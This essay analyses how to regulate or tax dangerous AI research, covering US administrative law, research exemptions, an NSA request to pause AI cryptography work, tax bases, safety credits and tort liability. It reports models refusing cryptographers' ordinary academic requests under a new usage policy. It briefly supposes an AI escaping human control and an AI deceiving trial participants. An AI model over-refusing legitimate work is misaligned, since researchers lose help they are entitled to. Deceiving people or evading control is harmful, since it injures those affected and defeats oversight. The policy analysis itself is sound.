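Two recent changes in US federal law make it risky for legislators who cannot define dangerous research to ban it in general terms and let experts fill in the details.

The first is the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency decided this could include moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held that such general words did not authorize an agency to restructure the energy market. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that AI licensing would also raise a major question. American private investment in AI exceeded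 $100 billion in 2024 and has grown greatly since.

The second change came with *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. They now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress banned "dangerous AI research" and an agency decided that the phrase included interpretability, a judge would consider the agency's reading but would not have to accept it.

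Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress has set. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does roughly this for its thresholds, with a stated criterion and a list of factors. Including such a clause is much safer than leaving the delegation unstated. These doctrines concern federal agencies, so they would not directly constrain California's emergency services office under SB 27, but the rules on vagueness and free speech also bind the states.

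An agency with proper authority may still be too slow. A significant federal rule can take up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review, not counting the time officials need to write it. These steps can total 240 days. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would halve in that time. Collecting information from more than nine companies can require a separate approval that takes over 200 days. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure. Emergency exceptions exist, but a federal court blocked the mask mandate for public transport during the Covid pandemic partly because officials had used one improperly.

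### How existing law protects research

Several laws avoid these problems by exempting research. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research shall be "free of constraint", and the AI Act's two research exclusions follow from the same principle.

Both exclusions have limits. The exclusion for scientific research covers only work done "solely" for that purpose, so a model built for both science and sale does not qualify. The exclusion for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a laboratory that tests an unfinished medical system on patients has to follow the Act's rules on such tests. The Act is less clear about models used only inside the company that built them. Under the Act's recitals, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used for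 research before they reach the market. A company using its newest model to develop the next one could cite the definition to argue that the duties do not apply, while a regulator could cite the recitals to argue that they do.

The US Commerce Department's export controls do not cover technology that arises from "fundamental research" if the researchers intend to publish it. The rules define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Companies can qualify as well as universities. The exclusion does not cover equipment, and it ends if the researchers agree to let a sponsor or the government decide what they may publish.

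The test is therefore whether the research is open, whatever its subject. The university group would be free to share its optimizer with anyone, while a company that kept the same optimizer secret might need a licence to give it to a foreign partner. This makes sense if the aim is to protect science and control private transfers of technology. But if a government feared the optimizer itself, the rule would exempt publication, which is the quickest way for the method to spread. The Atomic Energy Act takes the opposite approach and gives academics no exemption.

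### The request to stop cryptography research

In late 2026 the US government restricted some AI research without using any of this law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had told officials that their unreleased models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, all three paused such research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

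*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes accounts of a requested pause and says its work with the companies is meant to protect them from foreign spies.

Sources told Reuters that the NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what customers can do, and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) likewise finds the agency's legal authority unclear. A company that promised to withhold results for national security reasons would also lose the export rules' protection for fundamental research.

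A request appeals to officials because it can take effect the same day, and nobody has to define "cryptography research" well enough to satisfy a judge. Companies may also agree with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

An informal request can still be unlawful. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers "advice" about objectionable books, followed by visits from the police. In 2024 it confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing someone's speech. Whether the NSA's request was coercive would depend on what the companies feared would happen if they refused. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models,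 in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, companies might feel considerable pressure to comply with even a polite request. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue, though, and outside researchers might struggle to prove what officials had said.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. The companies announced no pause and defended testing models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to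 act.

The companies also cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose an attack on a system in use, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has an interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers share her view. Her distinction is also useful for drafting, because a duty to report a specific flaw and delay publication while engineers fix it needs only a narrow definition, whereas a ban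 on looking for flaws has to cover work that has not found anything.

On 8 December Anthropic wrote its own definition. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), the company's usage policy now forbids customers to use Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography "or to solve the mathematical problems its security relies on". The policy still allows bug-hunting in cryptographic code. Anthropic admits that its safeguards may block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and some number theory and complexity theory.

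Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. Nearly all the other sessions have nothing to do with cryptography, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the safeguards will stop a cryptographer. Grubbs, a cryptographer, has already heard from colleagues that the leading models now refuse their ordinary academic requests. The policy applies even to customers whom Anthropic has vetted for security work. Because it is a company's rule about its own product, a researcher who is wrongly refused can complain to Anthropic but would have little chance of challenging the definition in court.

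## Turning a definition into a tax base

A licensing office only has to decide whether a project needs permission, but a tax office must also work out how much the project owes. A tax on dangerous research therefore needs a quantity to measure as well as a definition. Various proposals would tax training data, arithmetic operations, tokens, profits or research spending. Officials could measure most of these reasonably well, but none rises reliably with the danger.

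### What a corrective tax needs

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments could tax a business for the harm it did to outsiders. Suppose a factory would make $30 profit on its next tonne of steel, but the smoke would do $50 of damage to the neighbours. A tax of $50 a tonne makes that tonne unprofitable, so the factory doesn't produce it. A more efficient factory that makes $70 profit a tonne pays the tax and keeps producing, which is also right because its gain exceeds the harm. To set the tax, the government needs to know the damage but not the factories' profits.

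*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sets three conditions for the quantity that such a tax counts. Officials must be able to verify it from records, it must track the harm or the closest thing they can measure, and the taxpayer must still be able to reduce it. Carbon dioxide emissions meet all three. A tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, so the tax on a thousand tonnes should be a thousand times the tax on one.

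Catastrophic risk from AI has no agreed price. Faivre and Cen call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the correct tax on a research project is $10 million if the project raises the probability of disaster by one in a million, and $1 billion if the increase is one in ten thousand. Serious researchers disagree about AI risk by at least that factor of 100.

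The harm also doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of research. The first company to reach a new level of capability may add most of the risk, and later companies with similar models may add little. Suppose five companies each use 10^26 operations, and the leader adds $1 billion of expected harm while the other four add $50 million each. A uniform tax that raises $1.2 billion charges every company $240 million. The leader then pays less than a quarter of the expected harm it adds, while each follower pays almost five times the expected harm it adds.

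Followers also add risk, since each additional company with a powerful model is another target for thieves and another competitor tempted to skip safety tests. But the difference in risk between the first developer and its followers is probably even greater for research than for models. A method only needs to be discovered once, so a second team that finds the same optimizer a month later adds almost no risk.

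A tax could instead depend on how much better a model is than the best existing one. Companies would then have a reason to let a rival go first, which a government trying to slow AI might welcome. But a developer couldn't calculate its bill without knowing how good its competitors' models were, including unreleased ones.

### Slowing research or raising money

Governments may want to tax AI without wanting less of it. Faivre and Cen distinguish taxes that discourage harm from taxes that share out AI's gains or pay for its regulators. The tax lawyer Reuven Avi-Yonah points out in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that a regulatory tax that worked perfectly would raise nothing, because the taxed behaviour would stop. A treasury that relied on a tax on dangerous research would therefore collect less revenue if the tax reduced that research.

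A tax meant to raise revenue and a tax meant to slow AI research can require opposite exemptions. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could raise revenue if machines replaced most human labour. While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI services that people buy for themselves, but not business uses. They advise exempting AI development from a tax on computing because the tax would discourage investment. They deliberately set aside taxes meant to change behaviour. A government that wanted to slow AI research would tax development because doing so would discourage investment.

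In the United States, a tax can be easier to pass than other legislation, because the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill but can pass tax measures by simple majority through budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen add that tax offices already have auditors and that companies already file returns. They also argue that a tax can put a price on a measurable activity without settling disputed definitions of AI. That is true of a tax on all the electricity that data centres use, but such a tax would also fall on video streaming and weather forecasting. To exempt those uses, a legislature would have to define AI after all. Faivre and Cen themselves ask whether electricity for a search engine counts, given that its results may later train a model.

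### Training data and operations

A tax on data alone would hit the wrong projects, because a study of word frequencies across the internet uses an enormous amount of text and poses no danger. One proposed formula therefore multiplies data by the size of the model:

Tax = Φ(after training) − Φ(before training), where Φ = max(*P* × *D* × γ − *A*, 0)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the training data in bytes, γ is a price that varies with the type of data, and *A* is an allowance that exempts small models. The developer pays the tax. Because of the subtraction, a company that adds data to an existing model pays only for the addition, and it cannot divide a long run into many small, untaxed ones.

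The proposal sets γ so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, roughly GPT-3, would owe $1 billion with no allowance. This makes γ about 1.27 × 10^−16 dollars. At the same price, a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents, so the formula clearly separates these two cases.

This tax base is less robust than it looks. OpenAI collected about 45 terabytes of web text for GPT-3 but kept only about 570 gigabytes after filtering. If the law counted the filtered text, the bill for the same model would fall from $1 billion to about $12.7 million. Reinforcement learning would largely escape the tax, because a model can train for months on problems that take up little storage. The start-up that distils a frontier model would pay only around $41,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, at about four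 bytes per token.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so a legislature could tax operations directly. The law could also count the operations used in reinforcement learning. Either the developer or the data centre's owner could pay the tax. Faivre and Cen warn that large companies would build their own data centres to avoid a tax that applied only to purchased computing. Taxing internal use as well would require a fixed charge per unit, since there would be no sale price to take a percentage of.

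Suppose the tax is $70 million for every 10^26 operations, about half the cost of the computing at $2 per chip-hour. The university group's whole optimizer study would owe $5,600. A developer that used the optimizer to halve a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would save $140 million in computing and $70 million in tax. The tax would make the optimizer 50% more valuable and give companies a stronger reason to look for more like it.

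A tax on operations encourages engineers to use less computing, which is a serious flaw if the tax aims to slow research. A carbon tax is meant to make engineers burn less fuel, but engineers who learn to use less computing make powerful models cheaper for everyone, including people whose models fall below every legal threshold. The revenue from a given capability would also shrink. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the tax on a model with the same capability would fall from $70 million today to about $2.6 million in three years.

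Some supporters want the tax to rise faster than the size of the run, so that it falls mainly on the largest models. If the tax rose with the square of the number of operations, a run half as large would owe a quarter as much. This would spare small projects, but better methods would also reduce the tax more quickly. The same $70 million bill would fall to about $96,000 in three years. A steep tax works only if officials know fairly precisely how large a model has to be to be dangerous.

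### Tokens

A token tax applies when someone uses a model. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines it as a surcharge on a model's tokens at the point of sale. If the tax is 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the AI company owes the government 10 cents. The revenue would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies of their own would also receive some. Companies below a revenue threshold would be exempt.

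Irwin and colleagues want a token tax to compensate for lost taxes on wages, and they exempt business-to-business services to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would miss the research that an AI company's own agents do on its next model, because the company sells nothing when it uses them this way. Faivre and Cen make the same point about training, most of which happens before any customer sends a request.

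Token use is hard to measure because companies divide text into tokens differently, and the same sentence can need more tokens in one language than in another. Many models also produce reasoning that customers never see, and a company could underreport it or secretly answer with a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the counts. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway has done with oil companies, and as a last resort inspectors would examine how the model generated its answers. They concede that the first two methods are unsolved problems, which would leave only inspections for now. A company that ran an open model on its own machines could avoid the system.

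They compare their token tax with a tax on operations. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and engineers then halve the operations this takes. The website is worth as much as before and still takes 1,000 tokens, but an operations tax would fall by half. This favours taxing tokens if the aim is to raise revenue. But their tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, so it would also fall if competition forced the company to pass on its savings. They accept that operations may be easier to audit and suggest that governments could use both.

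Zvi Mowshowitz criticized an earlier version of the idea in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was new. The programmer Brian Slesinsky had suggested a small fixed tax on each request a program sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving AI to run unsupervised in a loop. Mowshowitz objected that this would tax ordinary, fairly safe use and ignore training, where he saw the greatest danger.

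A fixed tax per call could also push people towards more powerful models. Suppose a task takes a small model twenty calls at 0.1 cents each, or a large model one call at 10 cents. Without a tax, the small model is cheaper, at 2 cents. A tax of 1 cent per call raises the small model's cost to 22 cents and the large model's to 11 cents. A percentage tax like that of Irwin and colleagues avoids this problem because it raises both prices in the same proportion.

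Other objections apply to both versions. A company's private use of its own models is hard to detect, an AI that has escaped human control will not report or pay the tax, and tax offices work far too slowly to stop a fast-moving danger. Countries that refused to collect the tax could attract the business. Mowshowitz would rather tax training runs, at a rate that rises steeply with their size, because large runs are easier to find and officials can check whether the developer of any model in use has paid. He may have underrated the danger of using models, since companies now run AI agents to do research, but a tax on customers' bills would also miss those agents.

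### Autonomous AI as a taxpayer

Avi-Yonah would tax the AI program as a legal person separate from the company that owns it. The proposal covers "autonomous AI", meaning programs that learn from their own experience and that their programmers cannot entirely control. Owners would be fully liable for damage done by any such program they hadn't put in a separate corporation, so Avi-Yonah expects every AI company to set one up.

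The program would then pay income tax at a rate linked to indices of the harm it causes, such as how often it makes up facts or how much copyrighted text it was trained on. If two programs each made a profit of $100 million, the one with good scores might pay 15% and the one with bad scores 35%. The $20 million difference would give the second program's owner a reason to improve it. Officials could revise the indices as AI changed. Each country would tax the program according to how many of its users lived there, because users are harder to move than servers.

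The definition leaves unclear which systems it covers. Language models learn during training, but most don't change their parameters as customers use them, so a strict reading of "learns from its own experience" might exclude ChatGPT, one of Avi-Yonah's examples. A loose reading covers nearly all machine learning.

For dangerous research, the tax base is a bigger problem than the definition. A model that a company uses only in its laboratory has no customers and no income, so it would owe no tax however badly it scored on the indices. The indices count errors that have already happened often enough to measure, so they work for false statements but not for a catastrophe. A separate corporation also limits how much the owner can lose, and limited liability is one of the reasons for regulating catastrophic risk in advance. Avi-Yonah deliberately confines the proposal to existing, narrower AI.

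### Research spending and the rules tax offices already use

A levy on research spending would come closest to taxing research itself. A company would pay a percentage of what it spent on researchers, computing and outside contractors, including spending on experiments that never led to a product. Several recent bills already use research spending as a criterion for which companies they cover.

Research spending measures effort rather than results. Eight chips at $2 an hour each cost about $11,500 a month. A 10% levy would charge the university group about $1,150 for the computing behind its optimizer, plus a tenth of its wages, even though the discovery could save a single large developer $140 million. Research spending is also easy to move, because a company can pay a foreign affiliate to do the work.

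Tax offices have long had to decide what counts as research, since many countries subsidize it. The United States has offered companies a research tax credit since 1981. To qualify, the work must pass four tests. The cost must be a research expense under a related part of the tax code. The work must seek technological information, relying on engineering, computer science, or the physical or biological sciences. The company must intend to use that information in a new or improved product, process or piece of software. At least 80% of the work must be a process of experimentation aimed at improving function, performance, reliability or quality.

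Software that a company writes mainly for its own administration, such as payroll, must meet three more conditions. It must be substantially innovative, it must involve significant economic risk, and the company must be unable to buy an equivalent. A chatbot for sale doesn't have to meet these conditions.

None of the tests for the American credit concerns danger. Making a model more capable improves its performance, and making it refuse dangerous requests improves its quality, so the credit can reward both equally. An interpretability study that isn't meant to lead to a product might fail the third test, which would make the existing subsidy slightly more generous to capabilities research than to some safety research.

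The credit's accounting rules would also distort a levy, because they generally count the rent a company pays for computers but not the depreciation of computers it owns. Under a 10% levy that used these rules, a laboratory that rented $1 billion of computing would owe $100 million on it, while a laboratory that used its own chips would owe nothing on them.

The Frascati Manual, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contains the main international definition of research. Under this definition, research must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The optimizer study clearly qualifies. The start-up's distillation probably doesn't, because it follows a known recipe, and a large company could argue that its biggest training run was also production rather than research. A levy that used this definition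 might therefore miss the case legislators were most worried about. The uncertainty requirement is also a problem for a corrective tax, because nobody can estimate the harm a project's findings might do without knowing what it will find.

Error and fraud have been common in Britain's research tax relief, even though inspectors only had to decide whether the work was research, not whether it was dangerous. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, estimated that error and fraud accounted for 16.7% of the relief's cost in 2020–21, or about £1.13 billion. The figure was 24.4% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, which was already twenty years old, and 3.6% in the scheme that large companies mainly used. Later estimates are lower, after the authority demanded more information and checked more claims.

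### Tax credits for safety research

Subsidizing safety research may be politically easier than taxing other AI research. The law professor Yonathan Arbel argues for such subsidies in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), which compares AI safety with treatments for rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave American companies a tax credit for testing these treatments, and hundreds of them later won approval. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit mattered because it changed how they spent that money. Arbel thinks AI laboratories are in a similar position. OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but by Arbel's account the team received only 1% to 2%.

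The full plan in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* combines a credit for safety research with incentives for customers who buy safe AI, and it takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public work on AI safety. An earlier draft, which the tax scholar Doron Narotzki reviewed, also included tax surcharges on companies that failed to meet safety standards. According to Narotzki, the credit would cover alignment research, interpretability, tests of resistance to attack, and training staff in secure design. Officials would start with broad, verifiable categories and refine them later.

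Rare-disease drugs are easier to define for tax purposes than AI safety. American law defines a rare disease mainly as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs qualify, so tax inspectors don't have to judge the science. Narotzki notes that AI safety has no widely accepted measures and that tax authorities may lack the expertise to assess companies' claims.

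The think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation has drafted a similar credit. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) would refund 25% of spending in eight areas, and the Treasury could consult technical agencies on the definitions. The areas include alignment and security, but also fairness, data privacy and "human-AI collaboration". A team that redesigned a chatbot to be easier to talk to might well qualify under human-AI collaboration.

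The proposal would require a company to publish its findings, which would let outside researchers check that the work was real. The company would also have to spend more than in the previous year, so that it couldn't collect money for work it already did. But publication doesn't solve the problem of overlap between safety and capabilities research. The interpretability team would qualify by publishing, and other developers could then use its findings to make their models cheaper to run.

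The value of the 25% credit is unclear. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives an example in which a company spends $40 million on qualifying research and may treat $10 million of its income as exempt from tax. That exemption saves $2.1 million at the American corporate rate of 21%, whereas an ordinary $10 million credit would save the full $10 million. Haykel also notes that a developer running at a loss may owe no income tax, so it might need a credit it could receive in cash or sell.

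### What relabelling is worth

Combining a levy on capabilities research with a credit for safety research gives companies a strong incentive to classify their research as safety work. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research, of which $100 million is safety work. It receives a 20% credit on the safety work and pays a 10% levy on the rest. If its accountants can plausibly describe another $300 million of research as safety work, the company avoids $30 million in levy and gains $60 million in credits.

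| | Original labels | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $100 million | $400 million |
| Other research | $1,900 million | $1,600 million |
| Levy at 10% | $190 million | $160 million |
| Credit at 20% | $20 million | $80 million |
| Net payment | $170 million | $80 million |

The company gains $90 million, although its researchers do the same work as before. It gains 30 cents for each dollar it relabels, 10 from avoiding the levy and 20 from the credit. On the interpretability team's budget of $10 million, the company receives $2 million if the work qualifies for the credit and owes $1 million if the work falls under the levy.

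Arbel regards the difficulty of telling safety work from capabilities work as the most serious objection to a credit, but answers that it would be "economically irrational" for companies to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies into capabilities research, because they already spend as much on capabilities as they want and would risk their reputations. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a safety credit would speed up capabilities research, but it doesn't deal with relabelling, which requires no diversion. The company in the example collects money for work it would have done anyway, and the public gets no extra safety research.

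Ordinary penalties may not stop this. American tax law generally adds 20% to an underpayment due to carelessness and 75% to one due to fraud. If inspectors catch the company, it owes the $90 million plus a penalty of $18 million for carelessness or $67.5 million for fraud. Ignoring interest and legal costs, relabelling is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 83% with the carelessness penalty, or 57% with the fraud penalty.

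Fraud would be hard to prove when specialists disagree about the category. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's test, researchers agreed on whether an article was relevant to AI safety only 75% of the time. A company could probably find a respected expert to defend most of its labels, especially for work like RLHF.

Cutting the rates would reduce the temptation to relabel research, but it would weaken the policy by the same amount, because a company gains the same 30 cents whether it moves a dollar from capabilities to safety or only relabels it. Relabelling is much cheaper, so the combined scheme works only if inspectors can tell the two apart. Officials could limit relabelling by restricting the credit to a short list of activities with few other uses, such as paying outside experts to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but the list would leave out a lot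 of valuable safety research.

### Charges that jump

Many proposals exempt companies below a threshold, and the size of the charge just above it affects how companies behave. Suppose a 10% levy applies to all of a company's research spending once the total exceeds $1 billion. A company that spends exactly $1 billion owes nothing, but just above that its bill jumps to about $100 million. Economists call such a jump a notch. If the company spends $1.08 billion, it owes $108 million, which is more than the $80 million cost of the extra research. Unless that research is extraordinarily valuable, the company will stop at $1 billion or pay someone else to do it.

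The levy could apply only to spending above $1 billion. The same company would then owe $8 million on its extra $80 million and would have little reason to stay below that threshold. This design collects less money from large companies and gives each company an allowance worth $100 million in tax. The law would have to treat affiliated companies as one so that a company could not split up to claim the allowance more than once.

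A notch is especially harmful when the threshold is a number of operations. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid a large charge at 10^26 would give up 1% of its computing and almost none of the model's ability. The government would lose the revenue and gain essentially no safety. Faivre and Cen warn more generally that thresholds add decisions about whether to relocate, restructure or stay just below the cutoff.

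Subsidies can have notches too. The credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation is available only if safety spending exceeds the previous year's. If the credit covers the whole amount, as in Haykel's example, a company that spent $40 million last year would apparently get nothing for spending $39.9 million this year but about $10 million for spending $40.1 million. A company planning to spend $40 million in each of two years would do better to spend $20 million and then $60 million, which would earn a $15 million credit in the second year for the same total spending. Crediting only the increase over an average of several earlier years would reduce both problems.

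### Taxing harm that nobody can predict

A tax might be less effective than a rule even if the government can measure harm well. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release an AI system to everyone at once or test it first on a limited group. The harm to outsiders grows with the number of users, nobody knows how large it will be, and the developer expects less of it than the public does.

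One option is to tax the actual harm after it happens. This works if the developer and the public expect the same amount of harm, but it can fail if the developer expects less. Suppose the developer expects a release to earn $60 million and cause $30 million of harm, while the public expects $100 million of harm. The developer plans for a $30 million tax bill and goes ahead, even though the public expects the harm to exceed the earnings. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company can ignore any part of the bill that it could never pay.

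A tax on expected harm, charged in advance, would stop that release. But it fails at the earlier stage, when the developer decides how many people to include in the test. Optimistic developers expect good results, so they overvalue testing and choose tests that are too large. To correct this, the regulator would need to tax each developer according to its optimism, which the regulator can't observe. If asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower rate. A single rate would leave some tests too large and others too small.

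Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the size of the test and then use the results to approve the system or require its withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants to test at least as widely as the regulator thinks best, so the limit produces the right test without anyone having to reveal their beliefs. The argument applies to taxes that charge a constant amount per user. A tax with a large enough jump could achieve the same result by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved plan, but it would in effect be a licence enforced by the tax office.

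This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. In a 2025 model without these private differences of belief, the economist Joshua Gans found that taxes set in advance can achieve the best outcome. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* also reached a different conclusion, finding neither approval nor compulsory testing sufficient alone and favouring compulsory testing combined with liability for harm. The 2026 version uses the public's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares, to evaluate every outcome. If that estimate is too high, the recommended policy will block useful systems.

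The model also concerns the release of AI systems, not research. A regulator can test a chatbot on a thousand people and withdraw it if the results are bad, but nobody can withdraw an optimizer once other engineers have read how it works. When a release is irreversible, the regulator in the model allows it if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbids it otherwise. Officials would have to make that choice for the university group before publication, using the same estimate of future harm they would have needed to set a corrective tax.

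## How much error each instrument can bear

A definition too inaccurate for a ban may be accurate enough for a reporting duty. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI research projects, of which 10 are dangerous. Officials have a test that catches 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The test flags about 58 projects, of which 9 are dangerous and 49 are harmless, and it misses one dangerous project.

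The test classifies 95% of all projects correctly, but 84% of the projects it flags are harmless, because harmless projects are much more common than dangerous ones. If only one project in 1,000 were dangerous, the test would flag about 50 harmless projects for every 1,000 it checked. Nobody knows the real figures for AI research.

### From a report to a ban

To compare the instruments, suppose each project has a budget of $10 million and a harmless one is worth $30 million to the public. A report costs $50,000 to prepare, and the tax is 10% of the budget. Under the licence, reviewers in a slower second round refuse 90% of the dangerous projects they examine and 10% of the harmless ones.

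| Instrument | 49 harmless projects flagged | 9 dangerous projects flagged | 1 dangerous project missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Spend about $2.5 million in total | Continue, but officials know about them | Continues |
| Tax | Pay $49 million | Pay $9 million and can continue | Continues untaxed |
| Licence | 44 wait, 5 stop | 8 stop, 1 gets a licence | Continues |
| Ban | All stop | All stop | Continues |

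The errors do little harm under the reporting duty, because officials can easily correct most of them when they read the reports. But reporting alone doesn't stop a dangerous project, so someone must have the power to act on a worrying report. The tax raises most of its money from harmless projects. The government can put that money to use, but some harmless projects will shrink or close, while a dangerous project with rich backers can pay the tax and continue.

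The ban stops one more dangerous project than the licence does, and 44 more harmless ones worth $1.3 billion in total. If delays cost nothing, the ban is better only if that extra dangerous project would have done more than $1.3 billion of expected harm. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, the project would have to raise the chance of the disaster by more than about 1 in 7,600. Two people who agree on the test's accuracy can therefore disagree about the ban because they disagree about the danger.

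A false alarm harms researchers first, and then the people who would have used their results. A fixed cost is hardest on small groups. The $50,000 report would cost the university group more than it pays to rent its eight chips for four months, while a frontier company would hardly notice the expense.

When a regulator licenses dangerous research by mistake, the public suffers any harm that results. Appeals do little to correct this error, because a company will contest a refusal but has no reason to contest a licence it should not have received. Officials may instead refuse too often, since people will blame them if research they approved causes a disaster but will seldom blame them for a discovery that a refusal prevented.

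If the harm is limited and reversible, catching nine out of ten dangerous projects prevents about nine tenths of it. But if all ten groups are close to finding the same dangerous method, and any of them would publish it, stopping nine only delays publication. If the test has a 90% chance of catching each project and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

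A more sensitive test might catch 99% of dangerous projects but wrongly flag 30% of harmless ones. The chance of catching all ten dangerous projects would rise to about 90%, and the number of harmless projects flagged to 297. Reports from those 297 projects would cost about $15 million, whereas banning the projects would cost the public $8.9 billion. A government worried about a single irreversible mistake can therefore ask for reports widely, but it needs a much better test before it bans anything.

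### Liability after the harm

Courts decide liability after someone has been hurt, so legislators don't have to list dangerous kinds of research beforehand. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability to be the main instrument of AI governance. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that an approval system needs officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts still disagree about both.

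Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that borrows its definitions from existing law. A developer would be liable if its AI system did something that would be a tort (a civil wrong, such as fraud) had a person done it, unless the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) says he would tax carbon but not AI risk, because AI risk is harder to measure and its harm is easier to trace. A victim can often link an injury to a particular AI system, but no one can link a flood to a particular car.

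Catastrophes are harder, because a court can't collect damages from a bankrupt company, and might not be able to collect any if the disaster is bad enough. Weil would charge companies for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

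The award depends heavily on the 0.2% estimate. A jury that estimated 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that estimated 2% would award $20 billion. Weil accepts that such estimates are very difficult, but replies that regulators have to make them too, and earlier, without the real failure that a jury can examine. The law would also have to change, because American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of compensation, which here is 200.

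### When a company cannot pay

Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. His main critic, Ketan Ramakrishnan, prefers negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ramakrishnan also co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their research spending.

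In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of that damage. Better ones cost $50 million and halve the chance. The company can lose only the $5 billion it owns, so under strict liability the better measures reduce its expected loss by 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, but cost an extra $40 million. It has no financial reason to buy them, though they would save the public an expected $1 billion.

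Under negligence, the company might avoid all liability by showing that it had taken the better measures, which gives it a reason to pay for them. Weil's punitive damages would help only if the company could pay them, since an award of $20 billion would bankrupt it just as the disaster would.

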